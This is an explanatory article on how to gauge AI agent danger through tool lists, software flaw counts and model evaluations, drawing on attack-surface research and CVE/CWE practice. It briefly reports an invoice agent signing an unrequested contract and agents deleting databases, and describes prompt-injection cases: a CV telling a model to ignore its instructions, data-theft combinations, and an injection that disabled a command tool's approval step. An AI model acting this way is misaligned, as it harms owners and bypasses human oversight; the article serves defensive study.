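# Capability Taxonomies and Vulnerability Counts as Measures of AI Agent Danger

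## What is being measured: available actions, software flaws and model ability

An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions as well as producing text. Agents now write code, send email and make payments, often with little supervision, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to judge how dangerous an agent is before anything goes wrong. The three main ways to do this are to list the actions the agent's tools allow, count the flaws in its software, and test what its model can accomplish. People often confuse these measures, partly because "capability" is the usual word for both the first and the third, but they can lead to quite different conclusions about the same agent.

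### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A notice from the US standards agency, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that passes text to the model, reads the reply, and carries out any action the reply specifies. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that a language model alone can draft a letter or recommend a stock, whereas an agent with the right tools can send the letter and place the trade. Stein calls the full set of actions open to an agent its action space, and distinguishes this from autonomy, which is how far the agent gets without a person directing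 it. An agent's tools determine its action space, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this standard form. The application running the agent first requests a list of the server's tools. The list gives each tool's name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts, such as a file path or web address. The model uses this list to select tools. When its output calls for one, the application sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, the server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model.

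Two details of the Model Context Protocol specification matter when measuring agents from such lists. A server's list can change over time and vary with the user's permissions, so two users of the same server may have different actions available. The specification also requires applications not to trust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server, because those notes are only its author's account.

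In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

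Prompt injection works because a language model receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and engineers solved it with a query format that prevents the database from ever treating user input as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. The damage depends on which tools the model can use, so a designer should assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker those tools directly.

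### One assistant, three records

Take a coding assistant that reads its owner's email (to pick up bug reports, perhaps), writes files and runs commands on the owner's computer.

A capability taxonomy is a list, sorted into classes, of the actions that an agent's tools and permissions let it take. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, offers two ways of sorting. The first is by function. The email reader is a sensor, in the class of perception tools, while writing files and running commands both count as running code, in the class of action tools. The second is by what a tool may change (nothing, some things or anything) and whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material. A coding agent confined to a trusted repository has full write access but is on the trusted side. The assistant in the example moves to the untrusted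 side, alongside agents that operate a whole computer, because its harmless-looking email reader takes in messages that anyone can send.

Two competent people could draw up such a list for the same agent and end up with quite different lengths. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) divides what an agent can access into nine "capability surfaces", including the filesystem, the command shell, the network, stored credentials and cloud services. A quick assessment would list the filesystem, the shell and whatever the assistant's mailbox needs. But a command can open a network connection or read a saved password, so a careful assessor would also count the network and stored credentials, unless a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) blocks them.

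A vulnerability count records errors in the product. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public classification of weaknesses, the general types of error that lead to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, a password written directly into a product's code. Suppose researchers find such a password in the assistant's mail component. They also find that the file-writing tool doesn't check file names, so an outsider can use a crafted name to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. The count is two. When the maker fixes both flaws, the number of open flaws drops to zero, but the assistant still reads email from strangers and runs commands.

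The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as something in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or that allows a breach of security policy. Under these rules, a well-documented change of settings by an authorised user should not count as a vulnerability, but an insecure default setting should. So if the owner knowingly lets the assistant run commands, the count doesn't change. If the maker had shipped the assistant with an unsafe version of the same feature already on, the count might go up by one.

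Prompt injection is hard to place in this scheme. David C calls it a class of vulnerability, but says some risk remains whatever product the owner buys to stop it. NIST separates the flaws that agents share with all software, such as errors in login checks or memory handling, from risks that come from the model itself. It puts hostile input in the second group, along with uncompromised models that misbehave without any attacker. A count of only ordinary software flaws could therefore be zero for an assistant that obeys instructions in a malicious email.

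A dangerous-capability evaluation tests the model rather than the product built on it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as checking whether a model has abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as cyberattack, deception or help with acquiring weapons. For the assistant, evaluators would test whether the underlying model can discover vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, and avoid detection once inside a system. They would not count its ability to read email. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet, off their list. In their scheme, a separate kind of test, the alignment evaluation, covers whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

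Results of this third kind are harder to find than those of the other two. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them. Existing results can also be hard to combine. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common testing framework, argues that earlier evaluations are tied to one vendor, cover a single ability, or report separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile.

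Changing one thing about the assistant at a time shows how loosely the measures hang together.

| Change | List of available actions | Open flaws in its software | Evaluation of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner removes the command-running tool | Shorter | Same, unless that tool had flaws of its own | Same |
| The maker removes the password from the code | Same | One fewer | Same |
| The maker swaps in a stronger model | Same | Same | Probably higher |
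| The owner adds a payment tool | Longer | Same, unless the new tool has flaws | Same |

### Two ambiguous terms

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, uses "capabilities" to mean the actions a system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. Shevlane and colleagues use the word to mean what a model is able to do. The assistant gains a capability in the first sense when its owner grants a permission, and in the second when a developer trains a better model. It is clearer to call the first an available action and the second a model ability.

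The literature doesn't divide neatly along this line. Khoo and colleagues' own catalogue includes planning and choosing the right tool for a subtask, which look a good deal more like skills of the model than like permitted actions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, keep "capabilities" for what is intrinsic to the system. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities around it, and "permissions" for what it has authority to do with them. Khoo and colleagues also use "affordances", but for the components and design of the agent, with "capabilities" as the actions these make possible. (MCP adds yet another usage, in which a server that "declares the tools capability" is merely announcing that it has tools to offer.)

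These definitions matter because they change what a claim means and what evidence it needs. Khoo and colleagues write that "Systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier". Under their definition, this means that systems with a longer list of available actions are riskier. They offer this as a reason to adopt their framework, not as something they measured. A reader who equates capability with test scores will take it as a claim about stronger models, which would need different evidence. Stein is more cautious, arguing that a large action space is not itself harm but leaves room for harmful actions. Actions are also confused with flaws. For example, in *Everyone Says AI Is Insecure, So I Measured It*, Christiaan Beek (2026) sorts tools by what they can do, regardless of known flaws, and then calls the rarest action a rare vulnerability.

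"Vulnerability count" can mean the number of flaws in an agent or the number of flaws the agent finds in other people's software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000 per cent. This increase is evidence of the models' ability, not of badly built agents. It belongs with the dangerous-capability evaluations, where finding flaws is part of what Shevlane and colleagues call cyber-offence. A higher count of this kind doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since the flaws already existed and a defender who learns of one can fix it.

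### What it would mean to predict harm

Any of these measures predicts harm if agents that score high on it are later involved in harm noticeably more often than agents that score low. To test this, someone could score a thousand agents today and check in a year which ones were involved in harm. Much of the evidence people offer is weaker than this.

Hindsight can distort assessments of agent danger. Stein mentions working agents that deleted live databases and exposed patient records, and says this happened because they had tools for irreversible actions. That explanation is reasonable, since an agent with no means of deleting a database can't delete one. But it starts from the agents that failed, so it doesn't show how many others had the same tools and deleted nothing. Hindsight can also affect the measure itself, because an assessor who has just read about a deleted database will remember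 to give database access its own line in the taxonomy. Assessors therefore need to settle on the measure before they observe the outcome.

In other cases the measure catches the dangerous agents only because it flags nearly every agent. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten of the thousand agents cause harm, and that a checklist had flagged 900 of the thousand, including nine of those ten. The rate of harm is one in a hundred among both the flagged agents and the rest, so the checklist did no better than choosing 900 agents at random. A useful measure has to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones, and a study of dangerous cases alone can't show that it does.

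"Involved in harm" also needs pinning down, because it covers several outcomes. An attacker may exploit a flaw, meaning use it in a real attack. An incident may occur, in which an agent in actual use causes or takes part in some damage or disruption. Or someone may suffer a loss, of money, data, health or life. It is tempting to treat these as successive stages of one process, so that a measure which forecasts the first must be some way towards forecasting the last. The coding assistant shows why that fails:

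- An attacker uses the password in the mail component to get in, a sandbox stops the attacker there, and the assistant carries on working. The attacker has exploited a flaw, but there is no disruption and no loss.
- The assistant misreads a request and wipes a project folder, which the owner restores from a backup an hour later. This is an incident with little loss, and no flaw of the kind that a CVE record describes played any part in it.
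- The owner uses the assistant to break into another company's network. The assistant works exactly as its maker intended, and the loss falls on a stranger.

A vulnerability score that forecasts exploitation accurately could therefore miss most incidents, if most resemble the wiped folder. A measure that forecasts incidents could still predict losses poorly, if a handful of incidents cause most of the damage. Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence, but published figures don't always separate them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists eight of its 30 agents as having "known incidents or reported security concerns", a category that combines actual incidents with warnings of possible ones. Testing a measure against that figure would not show which of the two it had predicted.

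Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. There is no record of an AI agent causing a loss on that scale, so nobody can run the thousand-agent comparison for it. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. This rule describes what could happen and gives no frequency to check. Researchers who want to test it have to study something easier to observe, such as uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful or risky task with an AI system than without one.

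## What theory says each measure can show

### Counting opportunities for attack

The choice between listing what a system allows and counting its flaws predates AI agents. In the early 2000s, Microsoft was working company-wide to make its software safer and needed a way to tell whether a new version of Windows was more secure. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing objected to both of the counts then in use. A count of bugs in the code leaves out undiscovered bugs, which an attacker may use, and gives trivial bugs the same weight as disastrous ones. A count of the CVE entries and advisories that mention a product doesn't reflect how the owner has set it up, including whether the patch is installed and whether the program runs with administrator rights.

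They proposed counting attack opportunities instead, meaning features that are more likely than others to be used in an attack. Together these features make up the system's attack surface, which covers the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or can use along the way, the channels for reaching them, and the access rights on each.

Howard had already listed 17 such features of Windows, and Pincus and Wing added three. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the score. An open network socket adds 1.0, while a named pipe, which outsiders generally can't reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs as administrator, so a service that does both adds 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist. The checklist lowered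 the score for Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Windows Server 2003 scored well below both predecessors.

The scores fit what users had seen, partly because Howard published the list of features in 2003, after the worms Code Red and Nimda had spread in 2001. NT machines with the web server were at far greater risk from those worms than machines without it, and Code Red didn't affect locked-down machines. Anyone choosing features after Code Red would have put the web server on the list.

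Howard and colleagues were wary of their own totals. Adding sockets to user accounts mixes different units, and two systems can have the same total while being exposed in different places. They preferred to compare one category at a time, between versions or configurations of the same system, and called it a big mistake to rank Windows against Linux this way. For agents, that supports comparing an assistant with and without its command tool, but not ranking two vendors' products by the length of their tool lists.

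### Two mail servers

The Windows features came from one expert's knowledge of one product. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) sets out a procedure that others could apply to a program's source code. The analyst lists the functions that receive data from outside the program (entry points), the functions that send data out (exit points), the program's communication channels, and the stored files through which an outsider could pass data in or out.

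Each item then contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the work, gives the counts and weights for two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus.

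| Server | Privilege of the function | Access the attacker needs | Entry and exit points | Damage ÷ effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Root (full control) | No login | 45 | 5 ÷ 1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | Root | User login | 31 | 5 ÷ 3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | Ordinary user | User login | 141 | 3 ÷ 3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | Special "cyrus" account | No login | 33 | 4 ÷ 1 | 132.00 |
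| Cyrus | Special "cyrus" account | Anonymous login | 33 | 4 ÷ 1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | Special "cyrus" account | User login | 33 | 4 ÷ 3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | Special "cyrus" account | Administrator login | 35 | 4 ÷ 4 | 35.00 |

The rows add up to 417.67 for Courier and 343.00 for Cyrus, the totals that Manadhata and Wing report in 2011. (The 2007 version also counted some functions that receive outside data indirectly. Its printed totals are 522.00 for Courier and 383.60 for Cyrus, although the terms it lists for Courier add up to 473.67. Courier's total is higher in every case.) The order reverses for channels, where Courier scores 2.25 and Cyrus 3.25, because Cyrus opens an extra network port for editing mail filters. The metric therefore doesn't rank either server above the other overall. An administrator worried about intruders gaining privileges would choose Cyrus, and one worried about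 open ports would choose Courier.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and they sometimes determine the result. Manadhata and colleagues also measured two file-transfer servers with almost the same number of entry and exit points, 107 for ProFTPD and 109 for Wu-FTPD. With the original weights, ProFTPD had the smaller surface, at 312.99 against 392.33. When they spaced the privilege levels much further apart, ProFTPD had the larger surface, at 1785.3 against 1672.1. The mail servers kept their order under almost any weights because Courier has many more entry and exit points. If two agents have action lists of similar length, their ranking could likewise depend on which actions the assessor thinks are worst.

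Manadhata and colleagues state that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. The surface indicates how easily an attacker could use whatever flaws the program has, and how much damage would follow. Since most code has some flaws, they advise choosing the program with the smaller surface.

Systems with the same vulnerability count can differ in who is able to exploit them. The Sasser worm of 2004 spread through one programming error in the part of Windows that handles logins. Windows 2000, Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 all contained the error, so it adds one to the count for each. According to Microsoft's bulletin on the flaw, MS04-011, an anonymous outsider could exploit it over the network on Windows 2000 and XP. On Server 2003 only a local administrator could, and an administrator already controls the machine. Attackers can sometimes reach a single flaw by several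 routes, too. Howard and colleagues trace a 2002 error in the Windows component that displays web pages, which an attacker could reach through a malicious site or an email to the victim.

Manadhata and Wing mostly tested whether the parts of their metric are sensible. They surveyed 20 system administrators and analysed 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins to check the steps of the method. They also examined security patches, expecting a repair to usually shrink the attack surface. Patches did so in 8 of 12 relevant cases for Firefox and 7 of 10 for the ProFTP server. None of these tests used the frequency of attacks as the outcome. The patch results come closest, but they show that the measure changes when a maker repairs a known flaw, not whether attackers succeed more often against programs with larger attack surfaces.

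### Whether a language model has an intended behaviour

Howard and colleagues also gave a formal definition of a vulnerability. They treat a program as a machine that moves from state to state by taking actions. Its behaviour, written Beh, is the set of all the sequences it can run through. A vulnerability is a difference between what the program can do and what its designers meant it to do:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

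Suppose a program should process inputs of up to 512 bytes and report an error for anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, the program may instead run code that an attacker has hidden in a longer input. That sequence of actions is in the actual set but not the intended one, so it is a vulnerability. In this scheme, an attack must include at least one action that involves a vulnerability, so a harmful sequence that stays within the intended behaviour isn't an attack.

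Agents can do damage in this way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can continue its work. Its permissions allow the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. There is no vulnerability if the intended behaviour is whatever the permissions allow, but the renewal falls outside the intended behaviour if that means the task the owner had in mind. OpenAI sensibly uses the task as the standard, but the task may exist only as a sentence or two of instructions and a good deal of unstated common sense.

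A length limit can be written in one line, but no one can write out every acceptable sequence of actions for an open-ended task. Prompt injection makes the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions even harder to draw, because the owner often wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that following such instructions is what makes language models useful. An assistant that books a meeting a colleague requested by email is working properly, but it does the same kind of thing when it forwards password resets that a stranger requested by email.

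The actual behaviour in the subtraction is also a problem, because a model's output is partly random and the right input might lead it to call almost any tool it has, in almost any order. The set of its actual behaviours is therefore close to the set of all action sequences that its tools and permissions allow. Nearly every agent with a consequential tool then has a vulnerability under the 2003 definition, so a yes-or-no answer is useless for telling agents apart. In theory, the capability taxonomy therefore describes the outer limit of what the agent can do. Removing a tool removes sequences from the set, while training the model to behave better usually just makes some of them rarer.

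Designers can still specify part of the intended behaviour by stating what must never happen. An agent might have to get a person's approval for every new contract, or never send mail to an address taken from a stranger's message. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gives the first formal definition of this kind for one class of attack, in which an outsider gets a privileged program to misuse its privileges. The paper relates the definition to information-flow integrity, which restricts how untrusted inputs can influence a program's trusted results. It studies a programming language, where that influence can be traced. For an agent, ordinary code outside the model can enforce some rules about what it must never do, and a CVE record can describe an error in that code like any other software flaw.

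### Combinations of permitted actions

The name for this class of attack comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers wanted their compiler to keep statistics on how people used it, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

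Hardy can't find a piece of code that was at fault. The compiler had to accept file names in other directories, because people used that feature legitimately. Checking for the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when its author wrote it, and by Hardy's account it became wrong when the engineers added the new permission. Someone reviewing the compiler's source code would have found no vulnerability to count, while a list of the compiler's permissions would at least have included the one that caused the loss.

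Hardy's remedy was to give a program a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. (Hardy calls this token a capability, which is another sense of a word that already has several.) The compiler would write statistics with its own token and debugging output with the user's, so the two kinds of authority could not get mixed up. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and endorses a simpler rule for them, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email, for example, would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

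Willison's version of the problem concerns data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. Each of these conditions is common and fairly harmless alone. When all three are present, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three, since it could read issues that anyone may file, read private code, and publish changes where others would see them.

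By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of demonstrated attacks on real products, mostly from researchers. These show that the combination can be exploited, but not how often criminals exploit it. Vendors usually fixed the product by closing the outgoing channel, which shortened its list of available actions, and left the model as it was.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Meta advises that, until there is a reliable defence against prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities in any one session: (A) processing untrustworthy input, (B) reaching sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing things or communicating externally. Meta's example of an agent with all three is a bot that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. The developer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, deny it access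 to real data, or require a person to approve each message it sends.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers agents that alter or destroy things as well as those that leak data. But Willison objected that the rule allows A and C together, even though an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without touching private data. Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that passes is therefore safer against one family of attacks, but the invoice agent could pass and still sign the contract.

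The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of actions. The table below shows the number of combinations for agents whose tools are split equally among reading untrusted content, reading private data and sending data out.

| Tools | Possible pairs | Possible sets of three | Sets of three with one tool of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 64 |

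Doubling the number of tools multiplies the routes for data theft by eight. But an agent with twelve tools has no such route if six read incoming mail, six read private files and none can send anything. The kinds of action matter more than the number of tools, but tools can be hard to classify. Willison notes that a tool that loads an image from a web address can send stolen data out in the address. An assessor who classifies that tool as "reading" will miss the route.

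Scores that add up tools one at a time have the same weakness. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface at each step of a task as the number of medium- or high-risk tools visible to it. It also gives a weighted version, because a plain count treats transferring funds and updating a calendar event as equally severe. The weights account for severity, but a mail-reading tool still adds the same amount whether or not the agent can also see a sending tool. The paper also measures how often the agent is missing a tool it needs next, which is sensible because an agent with no tools would get the best possible score, zero.

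### Expected harm

A prediction of harm needs more than a list of what could happen. It helps to think of each path to harm separately, where a path is a sequence of events that ends in a loss. *SoK* (2026), which maps the ways into agent systems, gives the conditions for abusing a tool that runs code: the tool has to be present, and the model has to control what goes into it. Prompt injection is often the step before. Expected harm over a year is then a sum over all the paths:

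expected harm = Σ (triggers per year × chance that a trigger succeeds × average loss when it does)

A trigger can be an attempted attack or a routine situation in which the agent could make a mistake. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to agents, includes paths to serious damage that involve no attacker, only unexpected model behaviour and automatic tool use.

The table compares two invented agents, and all its figures are made up for illustration. The search agent has twelve open flaws and two available actions, searching a company's manuals and displaying an answer. The office agent has one open flaw and eight available actions, including reading mail, sending mail, changing customer records and paying invoices. Both agents handle the same number of tasks and face the same number of planted instructions, and attackers try to exploit each flaw once every two years.

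| Agent | Path | Triggers per year | Chance of success | Loss per success (dollars) | Expected loss per year (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | Attack on a software flaw | 6 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Search agent | Planted instructions | 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 500 |
| Search agent | Mistake without an attacker | 1,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 500 |
| Office agent | Attack on a software flaw | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
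| Office agent | Planted instructions | 10 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Office agent | Mistake without an attacker | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 5,000 |

The total expected loss is 3,400 dollars for the search agent and 30,000 dollars for the office agent, so the office agent has almost nine times the expected loss with one-twelfth of the flaws. This ranking can easily reverse, even if the search agent keeps the same twelve flaws and two tools. If the search agent runs with administrator's rights on a server that also holds the payroll, a break-in could cost far more than 2,000 dollars. Above about 24,000 dollars per break-in, the search agent becomes the more dangerous of the two.

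The example also shows which part of the sum each measure informs. A list of available actions helps to identify the paths and puts an upper limit on the possible loss. OpenAI calls this limit the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can bring about before someone else has to make a decision. Suppose that requiring a person to approve the office agent's outgoing mail and payments cuts the success rate of planted instructions from 0.1 to 0.01. The expected loss falls from 30,000 to 12,000 dollars, but a simple list of the agent's tools would not change.

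A vulnerability count is a rough measure of only those paths to harm that involve software errors. Attackers leave many published flaws unused, so twelve flaws may lead to far fewer than twelve times as many attacks as one. Errors in the code that enforces an agent's limits are probably the most informative to count, because they reopen paths that the designer thought were closed.

Model ability mostly affects an attack's chance of success, and can raise or lower it. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes with invoices and recognise more planted instructions, but once deceived, it may also carry out a long theft that a weaker model would have bungled. The attack-surface work offers little help here, because Howard and colleagues assume that the systems they compare face the same threats, and Manadhata and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the attacker's skill. When an owner sets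 an agent to break into another company, the agent is on the attacker's side of their model, and the relevant surface is the victim's. The agent's own flaws and the number of its tools are then poor guides to whether it will get through, though a test of the model's hacking ability might be a better one.

None of the three measures gives the number of triggers, and neither does the research literature. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts 74 papers by the entry point that each one attacks and finds tool responses in 24, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in 5. These totals show which entry points researchers chose to study, and criminals may well choose others.

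The number of triggers also changes when defenders act, but the formula leaves this out because it treats each path separately. An attacker who wants a company's customer records may try another path when one is closed, so closing a path can reduce the risk by much less than the table's figure for it. *MATRA* allows for this by assessing an agent twice, once by its easiest path and once by all its feasible paths together. The easiest path is the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once, and the sum over all paths is better for mistakes and opportunistic attacks, which can come through any open path.

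## How CVE and CWE records are made, and why their totals mislead

The search agent and office agent were invented examples with known flaw counts. For a real product, an assessor would usually take the count from the CVE list, and several people have to make decisions before a flaw appears there.

### One flaw, from discovery to the yearly total

Amazon publishes Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents. One of its tools runs operating-system commands after asking a person to approve them. In versions before 0.8.0, a prompt injection could get the model to set the option "non_interactive" to true, which skipped the approval step. The attacker could then run any command on the machine hosting the agent. The full record of this flaw, CVE-2026-18733, appears in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database.

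Amazon made most of the decisions about the record. A company that registers as a CVE Numbering Authority for its own products decides which reported bugs are vulnerabilities and get an identifier. Amazon reserved this identifier on 3 August 2026 and published the record less than two hours later, listing version 0.8.0 as the fix.

If a product's maker has no such authority, the finder can go to an authority of last resort, such as MITRE, which runs the CVE list, or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, a 2025 USENIX Security study by Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, reports that these bodies assign identifiers with little or no verification because they don't know the code. A maker who objects has to show there is no vulnerability. If the finder still disagrees, MITRE may keep the record and tag it "disputed".

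Amazon also chose the weakness type, CWE-1427, and the severity score. A CVSS 3.1 base score adds a figure for impact to a figure for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The 0.56 is the weight for a high loss, and the cube is there because Amazon rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability all as high. The last four numbers in the second line represent an attack that works over the network, has low complexity, needs no account, and needs some action by a user. The sum is 8.71, which the rules round up to 8.8. If the attack needed no action by a user, 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would be 9.8.

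Amazon also scored the flaw 7.5 under CVSS 4.0, which adds a metric for whether the attack depends on particular conditions at the target. Amazon judged that it does. Neither score reflects where a given owner runs the tool, so an agent in a sealed sandbox gets the same score as one on a payroll server. The next day CISA added its own short assessment, listing no exploitation and a "total" technical impact.

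The record then goes into NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST used to analyse every CVE, adding a list of affected products and its own severity score. It stopped doing this in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263 per cent in five years (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises records that meet certain criteria, such as being listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST no longer routinely adds a second severity score where the numbering authority has supplied one, so for many flaws the only public judgement of severity now comes from whoever assigned the CVE, often the product's maker. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though every CVE record still counts as one in the yearly total.

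The CVE programme's future is unsettled. *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the US government has been the programme's only funder and proposes an internationally supported successor. The programme's contract nearly lapsed in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role into law.

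In September 2026 CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" for the CVE program, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, attributes the plan mainly to the volume of new CVEs, forecast to reach 96,000 for the year. Specialists told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that they supported the plan's aims but doubted parts of it. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, objected that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, an assessor can't reliably use a computer to count the flaws in a particular product.

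### A taxonomy of errors

CWE is a taxonomy, like the lists of agent actions, but it sorts mistakes, so it has an entry for failing to check a file name but none for writing a file. Mell and Gueye (2020), in *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types*, counted 808 weaknesses, arranged from broad "classes" to more specific "bases" and "variants". The NVD's analysts labelled CVEs using a selection of 123, which covered 98.8 per cent of the 12,760 vulnerabilities from 2019 that they had fully analysed.

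The best-known product of this labelling is the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses. Under the formula that the CWE website introduced in 2019, a weakness scores

D = F × (S − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100

F is the number of CVEs with that weakness, rescaled so that the rarest weakness gets 0 and the most common gets 1. S is the average CVSS score of those CVEs, and "lowest" and "highest" are the minimum and maximum of all the individual CVSS scores. If those scores run from 2 to 10, the most common weakness gets 37.5 if its average severity is 5. A weakness with an F of 0.4 and an average severity of 9 gets 35, so it ranks lower.

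Mell and Gueye found two faults in this method. The NVD's analysts gave each CVE only its most specific label, so CVEs filed under a subtype did not count towards the broader weakness. When Mell and Gueye also counted CVEs under the parent entries, the average number per weakness rose from 88 to 295. The formula also ranks broad and narrow categories against each other, a fault that the correction made obvious. Classes took 8 of the 25 places in the official ranking and 16 after the correction, although they made up only 29 per cent of the entries. An agent taxonomy that lists "network access" alongside "send an email" would have the same problem. Because F counts reports, the ranking also depends on what people look for and choose to publish.

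### What goes into a total

Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database spent years watching people misuse their data. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) lists four biases that affect the data before anyone counts it.

Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and which sources a database's staff have time to read. In August 2008, one researcher using a rudimentary method to find symlink flaws, which involve links between files, caused a visible spike in the ten-year record of such flaws. Publication bias comes from what people disclose. A prominent researcher who found flaws in industrial control systems stopped publishing them and kept the details to give a new business an advantage. Withholding flaws in this way lowers the count without making the systems safer.

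Abstraction bias comes from differences in how people split flaws up, so one database may give a single identifier to ten flaws that another lists separately. Measurement bias comes from errors in analysis. For example, analysts often assume the worst when they score a vague report, so a poorly described flaw can look more severe than a well-described one.

A year's total also keeps changing after the year ends. Martin, who blogs as Jericho, tracked the 2012 total in VulnDB, a commercial database, for almost eight years. His post *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target* reports that the total grew from 8,822 in January 2013 to 10,856 as staff worked through old bug trackers and release notes. Compared with the 7,911 vulnerabilities first recorded for 2011, that is a rise of 12 per cent using the earlier figure and 37 per cent using the later one (the post gives about 10 and 28). Neither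 rise is accurate, because the 2011 total was growing too. CVE covered only 4,765 of the 8,822 vulnerabilities in the first 2012 count.

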